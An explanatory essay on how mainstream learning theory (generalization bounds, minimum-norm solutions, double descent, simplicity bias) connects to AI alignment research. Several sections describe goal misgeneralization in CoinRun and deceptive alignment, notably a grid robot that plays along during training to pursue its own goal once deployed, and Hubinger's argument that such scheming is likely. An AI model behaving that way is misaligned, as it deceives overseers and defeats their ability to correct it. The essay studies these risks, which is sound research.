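# How Results from Mainstream Learning Theory Reach AI Alignment Research

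## Learning theory, alignment research and what counts as influence

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what machines can learn from examples, how many examples they need, and how well they will perform on new cases. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both fields now work on large neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the training data.

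Learning theorists mostly studied these networks out of scientific curiosity or in the hope of better engineering. Alignment researchers need to know what a network will do in situations its training did not cover, so a theory of how networks behave on new inputs should be useful to them. Whether they have used it is a separate and largely historical question.

### The two fields

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) presents the classical view, which divides a network's error on new data into three parts. Approximation concerns whether any network of the given design could do the task. Optimization concerns whether training finds a good one. Generalization, the part that matters most here, concerns whether success on the training data carries over to new data from the same source.

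Theorists do give safety as a reason for their work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list scientific, practical and safety-related reasons for wanting a theory. They also address AI safety researchers directly, writing that they hope to convince them that such a theory is possible and that the two communities should work together. This appeal suggests that they see safety researchers as a separate community that does not yet rely on their work.

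Funding for learning theory comes mostly from funders of basic science. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation and the private Simons Foundation jointly awarded two teams $10 million each over five years to study the foundations of deep learning. The US Office of Naval Research awarded another $7.5 million that year, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020). A newer Simons programme, which treats learning as a problem in physics, began in September 2025 and supports 17 principal investigators for four years, according to the Swiss university EPFL. Companies also fund some of the work. Theorists publish at the general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR), at the specialist conference COLT, and in journals.

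Alignment research has had different funders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defined deceptive alignment. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, supported *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at ICML in 2022. The two fields therefore share venues more than they share funders. But much alignment work appears first, or only, on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a search of academic citations alone would miss that part of the record. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trace public discussion of their subject to informal posts from 2016.

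### Networks that can memorize anything

Until about 2016, the standard product of learning theory was a generalization bound, an inequality of this form:

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The complexity term shrinks as the number of examples grows and rises with the richness of the hypothesis class, the set of all functions the model could represent. One common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points the class can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random labels of +1 and −1. A class that can match any labelling perfectly scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is useless.

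Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this view with a simple experiment. They trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With no added safeguards against overfitting, the network correctly labelled 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched 100% of the training labels, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing would achieve.

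The result also held on ImageNet, where a larger network fitted 95.20% of the labels after they had been randomly assigned to more than a million images in 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew.

In the random-label run, the gap between training error and test error is about 0.9, so the complexity term in any valid bound must be at least about 0.9. If that term depends only on the hypothesis class, the images and the number of examples, as in the classical bounds, it takes the same value in the run with true labels, because none of those things changed. The bound therefore allows an error of 0.9 in the true-label run, while the real error is about 0.14. The bound is true, but it cannot explain why the network did well.

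Theorists could not explain generalization by explicit regularization either, meaning the penalties and other techniques that engineers add to discourage overfitting. Using two of them, random image cropping and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

A natural repair was to count only the functions that training reaches. A two-sided uniform convergence bound guarantees that training and test error stay close for every function in a set at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where the trained model's test error is below a small number ε, yet any such bound is at least 1 − ε, even over that reduced set. In their experiments on handwritten digits, published bounds of this type also grew with more training data while the test error fell. Kolter later joined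 OpenAI's board.

Some theorists think the puzzle was overblown. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, but argues that another family of bounds, decades old, does the job. The simplest of them applies to a countable set of functions. Before seeing the data, one gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, and for an error measured between 0 and 1,

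test error of h ≤ training error of h + √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

The bound now depends on the weight P(h) of the function that training found, instead of the size of the whole set. If simple functions get more weight, log 1/P(h) is roughly the size of the trained network's compressed file, so a network that fits its data and compresses well has a guaranteed limit on its error on new data. Wilson cites a bound of this family which shows, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10.

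Alignment researchers have followed this dispute. In 2026 LawrenceC retold the random-label result on LessWrong in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. A reader responded to the sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, by recommending Wilson. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC softened the verdict on theory as a whole but still called both results damning for the older kinds of bound. LawrenceC counts some of the family of bounds that Wilson prefers among these older kinds.

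Wilson's numbers are hard to dismiss as a description of trained networks. But while a bound computed after training can show that a network turned out simple, it does not explain why training produced a simple network when so many complicated ones would have fitted the data equally well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Much theory since 2016 has addressed questions of this sort, through phenomena such as double descent (test error that falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model just fits its data, and falls again) and tools such as the neural tangent kernel (a measure of how far a training step on one input changes the network's output on another).

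### One example, two weights

In a small example, a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example is the input (1, 2), for which the right answer is 5. The model fits this example perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, including (1, 2) and (5, 0).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a single example, that direction is always a multiple of the input, here (1, 2). Suppose training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The prediction is 0, which is 5 too low, so the weights move by 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) to (0.5, 1), and the prediction becomes 2.5. The next step leads to (0.75, 1.5) and a prediction of 3.75. The error halves with each step, and the weights approach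 (1, 2). They can never reach (5, 0), because it is not a multiple of (1, 2).

On a new input, (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (5, 0) predict 5. Every perfect fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and it predicts 1 + 2t on the new input. Since t can be any number, the training example doesn't constrain this prediction. The algorithm and its starting point determine it together. For example, the same gradient descent ends at (5, 0) if it starts from (4, −2).

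Inductive bias is whatever leads a training procedure to one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In the example, the bias favours small weights, since (1, 2) is the shortest solution, with a length of about 2.2 against 5 for (5, 0). Implicit regularization is an inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm itself, with no penalty term added to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). Gradient descent keeps the weights small in the example without such a penalty because it starts at zero and moves only in directions given by the data.

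Zhang and colleagues give the general version for linear models. When there are more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, or length. They computed that solution directly for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a similarity score between every pair of images, and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularization. Another of their results suggests that a small norm does not fully explain low test error, because a preprocessing step raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

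It is also unclear how much of the bias in real networks comes from the optimizer. Wilson points to experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a draw fit the training data. These networks generalized about as well as networks trained in the usual way. If that holds widely, most of the bias comes from the network's design, which makes good solutions far more numerous than bad ones, and the optimizer adds only a little. This would still be an inductive bias, but the narrower concept of implicit regularization would become somewhat less important.

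### The coin at the end of the level

The example with two weights has a counterpart that worries alignment researchers. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether game-playing agents can handle levels they have not seen, not specifically for alignment research. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In CoinRun, only the coin brings reward.

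Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. The reward was correct throughout, so it did not cause the failure. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward on every training level, just as (1, 2) and (5, 0) give the same answer on the one training example. Moving the coin is like testing on the new input (1, 0), where the two solutions give different answers. Langosco and colleagues write that the model's behavior then depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm lead it to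 the unintended goal.

Later work has reproduced the effect. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in this game by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Varying the coin's position is like adding a second data point that rules out (5, 0) in the small example.

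The parallel is limited because one can derive the solution that gradient descent will reach for the linear model, whereas nobody derived in advance that the agent would run right. Langosco and colleagues could say only that moving right appeared easier to learn. Their agent also had no single wrong goal. One trained component chose actions, and another estimated how promising a situation was. The estimates were highest at the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

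A second gap, which affects what alignment researchers could borrow, is that the bounds discussed above concern new data from the same source as the training data. An agent that always runs right does very well on new levels of the original game, so even a perfect bound would indicate no problem. The part of learning theory relevant to the moved coin is the study of which solution training selects.

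### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues had described the same ambiguity two years earlier with an imaginary agent that trains in mazes where every door is red, and so might learn to seek either doors or red things. They also described a more troubling possibility, called deceptive alignment or scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Suppose a model has acquired a goal of its own that extends beyond the current round of training, understands what training rewards, and expects training to change its goal if it scores badly. Scoring well is then the best way for it to protect that goal.

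Their illustration is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It goes through two rounds of training, then three rounds of deployment with its weights fixed. If it heads for B during training, an update will make it head for A instead, and it will never visit B in deployment. Its best plan for reaching B is therefore to visit A in both training rounds and B in all three deployment rounds.

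During training, this robot behaves exactly like one whose goal is simply to reach A, which is the same problem as with the coin. More varied levels helped the CoinRun agent because they exposed its mistake, but a deceptively aligned model would do well on the added levels too, for as long as it could recognize them as training. If behaviour in training cannot distinguish the two models, inductive bias determines which one training produces. That is why arguments about deceptive alignment so often use results from learning theory.

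### Cited, used, built on

Similarity between two ideas is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because people can arrive at the same idea independently. Langosco and colleagues trace their problem to mainstream work on underspecification (the finding that many different models fit the same training data) and to the difficulty of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They do not credit the theory of minimum-norm solutions as a source.

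This section separates three grades of influence. A result is *cited* when alignment work mentions it. It is *used* when an argument or method depends on it, so that without the result the argument would lose a step or the method would stop working. It is *built on* when new work extends it, for instance by proving a more general version or by turning a theoretical quantity into a measuring tool. A theorem that started from the minimum-norm result and predicted which goal gradient descent selects in a game like CoinRun would be a clear case of building on a result.

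Some papers are hard to classify. Langosco and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, on the tendency of networks towards simple functions, when they suggest why a wrong goal might be easier to learn. All their experiments would stand without that reference, which makes it a citation. But the suggestion is part of their account of what causes the failure, so a generous reader could call it use. They plainly used CoinRun, but it is a benchmark, not a piece of theory. LawrenceC's posts explain two theoretical results at length, but the grade depends on whether some claim about alignment relies on those results, not on the length of the explanation.

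A missing citation proves little about whether an author ignored a result. The author may have learned of it second-hand from a forum post, or it may not be relevant, as when a bound assumes unchanged data but the coin has moved. A result counts as ignored when it was public in time, it bears on a step that the argument needs, and the argument proceeds as if the result did not exist. Someone who argued in 2020 that a network with more parameters than data points must fail on new data would have ignored the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Misreading a result is a different failure, and counting citations would treat it as influence. Someone who cited the same experiment as proof that networks only memorize would have misread it, because the network that memorized random labels also classified 85.75% of the test images correctly when trained on true labels.

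## Double descent in arguments about misaligned goals

As models grow, their test error can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. Learning theorists studied this pattern, called double descent, as a puzzle about overfitting. In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that defined deceptive alignment, used it to argue that making models larger would not remove the risk that they acquire goals of their own. Whether the theory supports that argument depends largely on what causes the second fall in error.

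### The second descent

Statistics textbooks draw test error against model size as a U-shaped curve. A model with too few parameters misses real structure in the data, while one with too many also fits the noise, so a middle size does best. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model fits its training data perfectly. Test error peaked at the threshold and then fell again, typically below the lowest point of the U.

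One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random initial values. Training adjusted only the second layer's weights, one for each random feature that the first layer computed. With 10,000 features, the network fitted the training digits perfectly but was useless on new ones. With more features, its accuracy on new digits rose sharply and passed that of the best small network.

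Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data, and Belkin and colleagues always chose the set with the smallest norm. A larger model has more sets to choose from, so the smallest norm can be smaller. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve looked smoother. They explain the second descent by arguing that smooth functions suit many real datasets and that larger models come closer to the smoothest perfect fit. They saw the same pattern in small networks with every layer trained, but they describe the bias towards small norms in those networks as a conjecture.

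### Model size, training time and data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in the kinds of network engineers use. The team included Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and the Harvard theorist Boaz Barak, who later took up alignment work. They trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the training images wrong labels. Test error again peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit the training set.

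They also found double descent over training time. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. Longer training raises this number, so a single network can cross the threshold while it trains. In a large network, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting its training data, and fell again as training continued for up to 4,000 passes through the data. A medium-sized network that only just fitted the data by the end showed the ordinary U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best.

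More data can push a model back towards the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English from either 4,000 or 18,000 examples. The larger set generally gave a lower test loss. But fitting 18,000 examples takes a larger model, so the peak moved towards larger sizes, and some intermediate-sized models had a higher test loss with 4.5 times as much data.

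Wrong labels made all these effects stronger. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, one family of networks showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the researchers added label noise. Peaks also appeared without added noise on the harder CIFAR-100 images and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for anything in the data that the model cannot easily capture. They explain informally that a model at the threshold has effectively one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. A larger model has many ways to fit the same labels, and training finds one that does little damage.

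### The peak in linear regression

This explanation is exact for linear models. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analysed regression with the minimum-norm solution, the one that gradient descent reaches from zero in the two-weight example. In their simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of data points, s² the variance of the noise in the labels, and r² the squared length of the true weights. As the model and dataset grow with g fixed, the expected squared error in predicting the noise-free answer approaches the sum of two terms:

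variance = s²g/(1 − g) if g < 1, and s²/(g − 1) if g > 1

bias = 0 if g < 1, and r²(1 − 1/g) if g > 1

The variance comes from noise in the training labels. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging over that noise, and arises because n examples give information about only n directions of a weight vector that has more than n entries. The table applies the formulas to the case r² = 5s², with every entry in units of s². The last column uses a related formula for the expected squared length of the learned weights.

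| g | Variance | Bias | Total error | Squared length of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

A small example shows why the variance falls again. Suppose a model has one weight and one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a label that noise has raised by 1. The weight must be 10 too high to fit that label. If we add a second feature whose value in this example is 1, the smallest weights that fit the same noise are about 0.1 and 1, so the squared length of the error in the weights drops from 100 to about 1. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* traces the peak in linear regression to three factors that must occur together, and in its experiments on real data the peak vanished when any one of them was absent. Having as many parameters as examples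 is therefore not enough to produce the peak.

The same formulas show how more data can increase the error. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the number of parameters and varying the number of examples. With 1,000 parameters, going from 500 examples to about 909 lowers g from 2 to 1.1 and raises the total error in the table from 3.5 to 10.45.

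The table also gives a reason not to infer simplicity from good generalization. Between g = 2 and g = 5 the weights get much shorter, so the larger model is simpler by that measure, but its total error rises. In this isotropic case, the lowest error occurs below g = 1. How much a small norm helps depends on how well it suits the task. Hastie and colleagues get a curve more like that of neural networks, where error can keep falling as the model grows, when the features are correlated and the true weights lie along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

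### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) appeared on the day the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues was announced. A second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), followed twelve days later and explained why the result mattered for safety. It argued against a view Hubinger had sometimes heard, that inductive biases would stop mattering as models and datasets grew. The view has a basis in Bayesian statistics, where a prior (the weight each hypothesis has before any data) loses influence as evidence accumulates.

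Hubinger's reply begins with models past the interpolation threshold, all of which fit the training data perfectly. A larger model there cannot do better by fitting the data better, so its advantage must come from the inductive bias of training, which selects from a larger set of solutions. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, then among models that fit perfectly, larger ones are simpler, even though they have more parameters.

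The next step in the argument concerns learned optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions scoring well on some internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had argued that such models are simple, compressed policies, since one general search procedure can replace many separate rules. If simplicity still matters at large scale, this reason to expect learned optimizers still applies. The same preference for simplicity could also favour a simple proxy goal over the goal developers intended, so the problem would remain in larger models.

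Hubinger had already included the result of Belkin and colleagues in talks about learned optimization. The argument relies on double descent to get from a claim about simplicity to a claim about large models. In the comments on the second post, readers challenged nearly every step of the argument.

### Training that stops early

One commenter objected that the peak appears only if engineers train models for far longer than necessary. In practice, engineers often use early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data stops improving. The commenter wrote that with early stopping, bigger models and more data always help. In its summary of the experiments, OpenAI also describes double descent as occurring when engineers don't use early stopping or regularization. The objection is slightly too strong, since Nakkiran and colleagues found one setting, CIFAR-100 with clean labels, in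 which a peak remained at an intermediate model size even with the best stopping time.

A well-chosen penalty can also remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the training loss. They proved that with isotropic Gaussian features and the best choice of λ, more data never raises the expected test error, and they proved a similar result for model size. The best λ for a model with d weights is ds²/r², where s² is the noise variance and r² is the squared length of the true weights. In their example with 500 weights, s² = 0.25 and r² = 1, the best λ is 125. Tuned penalties also mitigated double descent in their experiments with convolutional networks. However, they constructed a case, with noise that varies from input to input, where more data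 raises the expected test error even at the best λ.

The peak disappears in these results, but inductive bias still matters, because a ridge penalty is itself a preference for small weights and applies at every model size. The commenter similarly held that larger models and better biases both improve performance smoothly across the whole range. Hubinger's claim that bias continues to matter can therefore still hold, but the objection undermines the sharp break between two regimes, in which fit to the data drives progress before the threshold and inductive bias drives it afterwards.

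### Smoothness and description length

The step from inductive bias to simplicity is weaker. Hubinger's first post quotes Belkin and colleagues at length but leaves out what they mean by "simple". They wrote that the functions larger models find "have smaller norm and are thus 'simpler'". The quotation omits the norm and an earlier statement that the relevant bias is smoothness, so a finding about smooth functions becomes one about simple functions in general, though square brackets mark some of the edits and the second post presents the link to simplicity as a condition readers may or may not accept.

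Another commenter explained why the difference between smoothness and description length matters. A function is smooth if its output changes gradually with its input, while its description length is the number of bits needed to specify it. A tall square wave has abrupt jumps but a short description. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. The commenter argued that the case for learned optimizers relies on description length. Several later arguments about scheming rely on it too. If gradient descent favours smoothness instead, that preference gives no clear reason to expect learned optimizers or scheming.

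Which functions have a small norm depends on the model. In the blog version of *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues fit noisy points from a cubic curve with a polynomial of degree 1,000. It passes through every point yet stays close to the true curve. A reader noticed that the basis polynomials were scaled so that low-degree terms added less to the norm. The reader found that with equal scaling, the high-degree polynomial overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the change and agreed that the scaling mattered. Their new curve was fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, and it still did better than a polynomial of degree 20.

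Later theory partly supports the claim that larger models can be simpler. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the parameter count rises first because a single tree gets more leaves and then, once the tree cannot grow further, because the researchers average more trees. Error falls again exactly where this switch happens, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by switching earlier. Linear regression has a similar but hidden switch. Past the threshold, extra features improve the set of directions that a model of fixed size can use, instead of adding fitted dimensions.

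Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective count, based on how strongly each prediction depends on individual training labels. A method that averages the k nearest of n labels has n/k effective parameters, so with 10,000 examples the count is 10,000 for k = 1 and 1,000 for k = 10. On new inputs, the effective count falls as models grow past the switch, and plotting error against this count restores the usual U-shaped curve. Larger models are simpler in this sense, but the effective count measures smoothing, and the study does not cover deep networks.

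Wilson offers evidence that bears more directly on description length, citing measurements in which larger trained networks can be compressed into smaller files than smaller networks can. He attributes the second descent to the growing share of flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. Flat solutions need less precision to store. His account draws on effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues object that this measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because there it does not fall once parameters outnumber examples. The explanation remains in dispute, but the compression results support Hubinger's claim more directly than the double descent curve did. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (November 2026) explores the connection further.

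### Simple functions that are not optimizers

Even if training favours short descriptions, it might not favour learned optimizers. The commenter who distinguished smoothness from description length compared the inference to reasoning that a cat is probably a dog because both are mammals. Optimizers and the functions that gradient descent finds may both be compressible without overlapping. Double descent provides no evidence about whether they overlap, because the experiments measured error on images, digits and translations and did not test whether any network performed an internal search.

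Another reply gave a reason to doubt the overlap. A search algorithm has a short description because it repeats the same steps many times. But a basic network uses each weight only once per input, so it would need a separate copy of the procedure for every repetition, and training would have to produce each copy independently. A transformer reuses its weights across the words of a text, but in parallel, which does not help with steps that depend on one another. The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they feed each word they produce back in as input and can repeat a procedure that way. It still shows that a function's simplicity depends on the machine that runs it.

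### One pass over the data

Developers often train large language models for about one pass over their data, so the loss on each new batch is close to a test loss. That loss does not approach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. By the definition of Nakkiran and colleagues, such a model has not reached the interpolation threshold, even if it memorizes some repeated passages. Their translation models were trained differently, for 80,000 steps on comparatively small datasets.

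*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. It gives early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, as possible reasons. Wilson notes that many language models do not have more parameters than data points. Belkin and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about image models, estimating that fitting ImageNet perfectly might take about a billion parameters, one for each combination of a million images and a thousand classes. Many networks of the time were smaller, so the classical U-shaped curve described them better.

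The argument in Hubinger's second post applies only if modern machine learning is mostly past the threshold. The main training run of a language model probably doesn't meet that condition, though later training on small datasets that developers repeat several times may come closer. A further reply pointed out that a larger model relies more on its inductive bias if the data stays the same, but that more data reduces this reliance if the model stays the same. Hubinger answered that the firm conclusion was about models of different sizes trained on a fixed dataset. Developers have usually increased both model size and data, and double descent does not settle which effect is larger.

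But the conclusion that inductive bias still determines some important choices at scale does not depend on double descent. In CoinRun, for example, training on more levels with the coin in its usual place would not have ruled out the wrong goal. This ambiguity supports Hubinger's concern better than double descent does, though it does not show which goal the bias would favour.

### Memorized examples in toy networks

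Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic put double descent to a different use in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that small networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Those experiments used unlimited data, so the networks could not overfit. The researchers trained the same toy networks on limited datasets in the new study.

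With little data, the networks stored individual training examples in superposition. As the data increased, they shifted to storing general features, and test loss showed double descent during the transition. Anthropic's summary gives an intuition for why networks might store examples in superposition. A language model would waste neurons if it reserved one for each passage it memorized. Since the passages never occur at the same moment, many can share neurons without interfering.

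The study builds on the earlier result by using a curve of test errors to draw a conclusion about what a network represents, but it is only distantly related to the argument about goals. In a LessWrong discussion, one of its authors called the double descent a bonus and said that the important finding was the two regimes. The author also mentioned an extension by Adam Jermyn in which some examples were repeated and both kinds of storage coexisted. The networks are very small, and Anthropic calls the investigation very preliminary.

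Others have extended this work. *More findings on memorization and double descent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replicates some of the findings, partly because understanding memorization might help to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific input triggers. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) relates double descent to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits in a network.

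An interpretability researcher also influenced learning theory work on double descent. In 2019, Christopher Olah, a co-author of the Anthropic study, suggested that Nakkiran and colleagues plot test error against both model size and training time. They credit that suggestion with leading them to investigate double descent over the course of training.

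## Simplicity bias in the debate over deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers who discuss inductive bias in connection with deceptive alignment have mostly focused on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn functions that are simple by some stated measure. Learning theorists have measured this bias in fairly small networks. People on both sides of the scheming debate appeal to it, often with different measures of simplicity in mind.

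### Functions from random weights

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. Their paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examines which functions random weights produce. It is the theoretical paper that Langosco and colleagues cited.

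With two weights, one can work out the map by hand. Suppose a model outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the only possible inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). There are eight ways to label these three inputs. If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, they are both positive a quarter of the time, so the model outputs 1 for every input, and both negative another quarter of the time, so it outputs 0 for every input. In the remaining half of the draws, the signs differ and the model produces one of four mixed labellings, each with probability 1/8. It cannot produce the other two mixed labellings. The two constant functions are a quarter of the eight labellings but account for half of the random draws.

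Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the same exercise on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed the curve 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), where r is a function's rank from most to least common. By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would appear twice.

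The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method (Lempel-Ziv) could shorten their list of 128 outputs a great deal. A general result from information theory predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). The inequality describes the form a bias must take if there is one, but it does not prove that any particular network is biased. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling experiments. A four-layer image network labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs showed a similar pattern under another measure of complexity.

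Valle Pérez and colleagues' result applies to networks with randomly chosen weights. To extend it to trained networks, they had to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data perfectly, so that a function's chance of emerging from training depends on how much of the weight space it occupies.

### Trained networks and lucky draws

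In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption. One of them, Joar Skalse, had also co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

The team compared training a network to fit its data with drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw happens to fit. Random drawing would take far too long, so they estimated its outcome with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

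In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. The researchers counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions fit the training data perfectly. They trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They also took a million samples from the Gaussian process.

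The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results under both methods, and each function's probability under one method was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random samples. Such low error is remarkable for random weights, because more than half of all possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong. The two methods also agreed fairly well on clothing photographs, film reviews and ionosphere measurements, and for several other network designs and variants of SGD.

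Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts and that the optimizer makes second-order differences. They could not check this for inaccurate functions, because training almost never finds them, so they only conjecture that SGD's bias toward accurate functions is as steep as the Gaussian process's over the whole range of accuracy. Wilson's 2025 argument that a network's design matters more than its optimizer relied on similar experiments.

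Theorists also describe simplicity in terms of frequency. One can write a function as a sum of waves, some of which vary slowly with the input and some quickly. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the slow, low-frequency waves first and the fast ones later or not at all. If the target is a broad hill covered in fine ripples, a network typically learns the hill early. This bias is closer to a preference for smooth functions than to a preference for functions with short descriptions.

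### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. The argument assumes training so varied that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can score well. Such a model could have any of three motives for behaving well. It could have the developers' goal built into it, it could aim at whatever the developers want and use its knowledge of the world to work out what that is, or it could be deceptively aligned, with an unrelated long-term goal of its own.

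Because researchers understand inductive biases poorly, Hubinger considers two possibilities. If path dependence is high, chance events early in training determine the final model. In one study, copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data generalized very differently. Under high path dependence, Hubinger expects a model to start with rough proxies, such as moving right in CoinRun, and asks which change would raise its score fastest.

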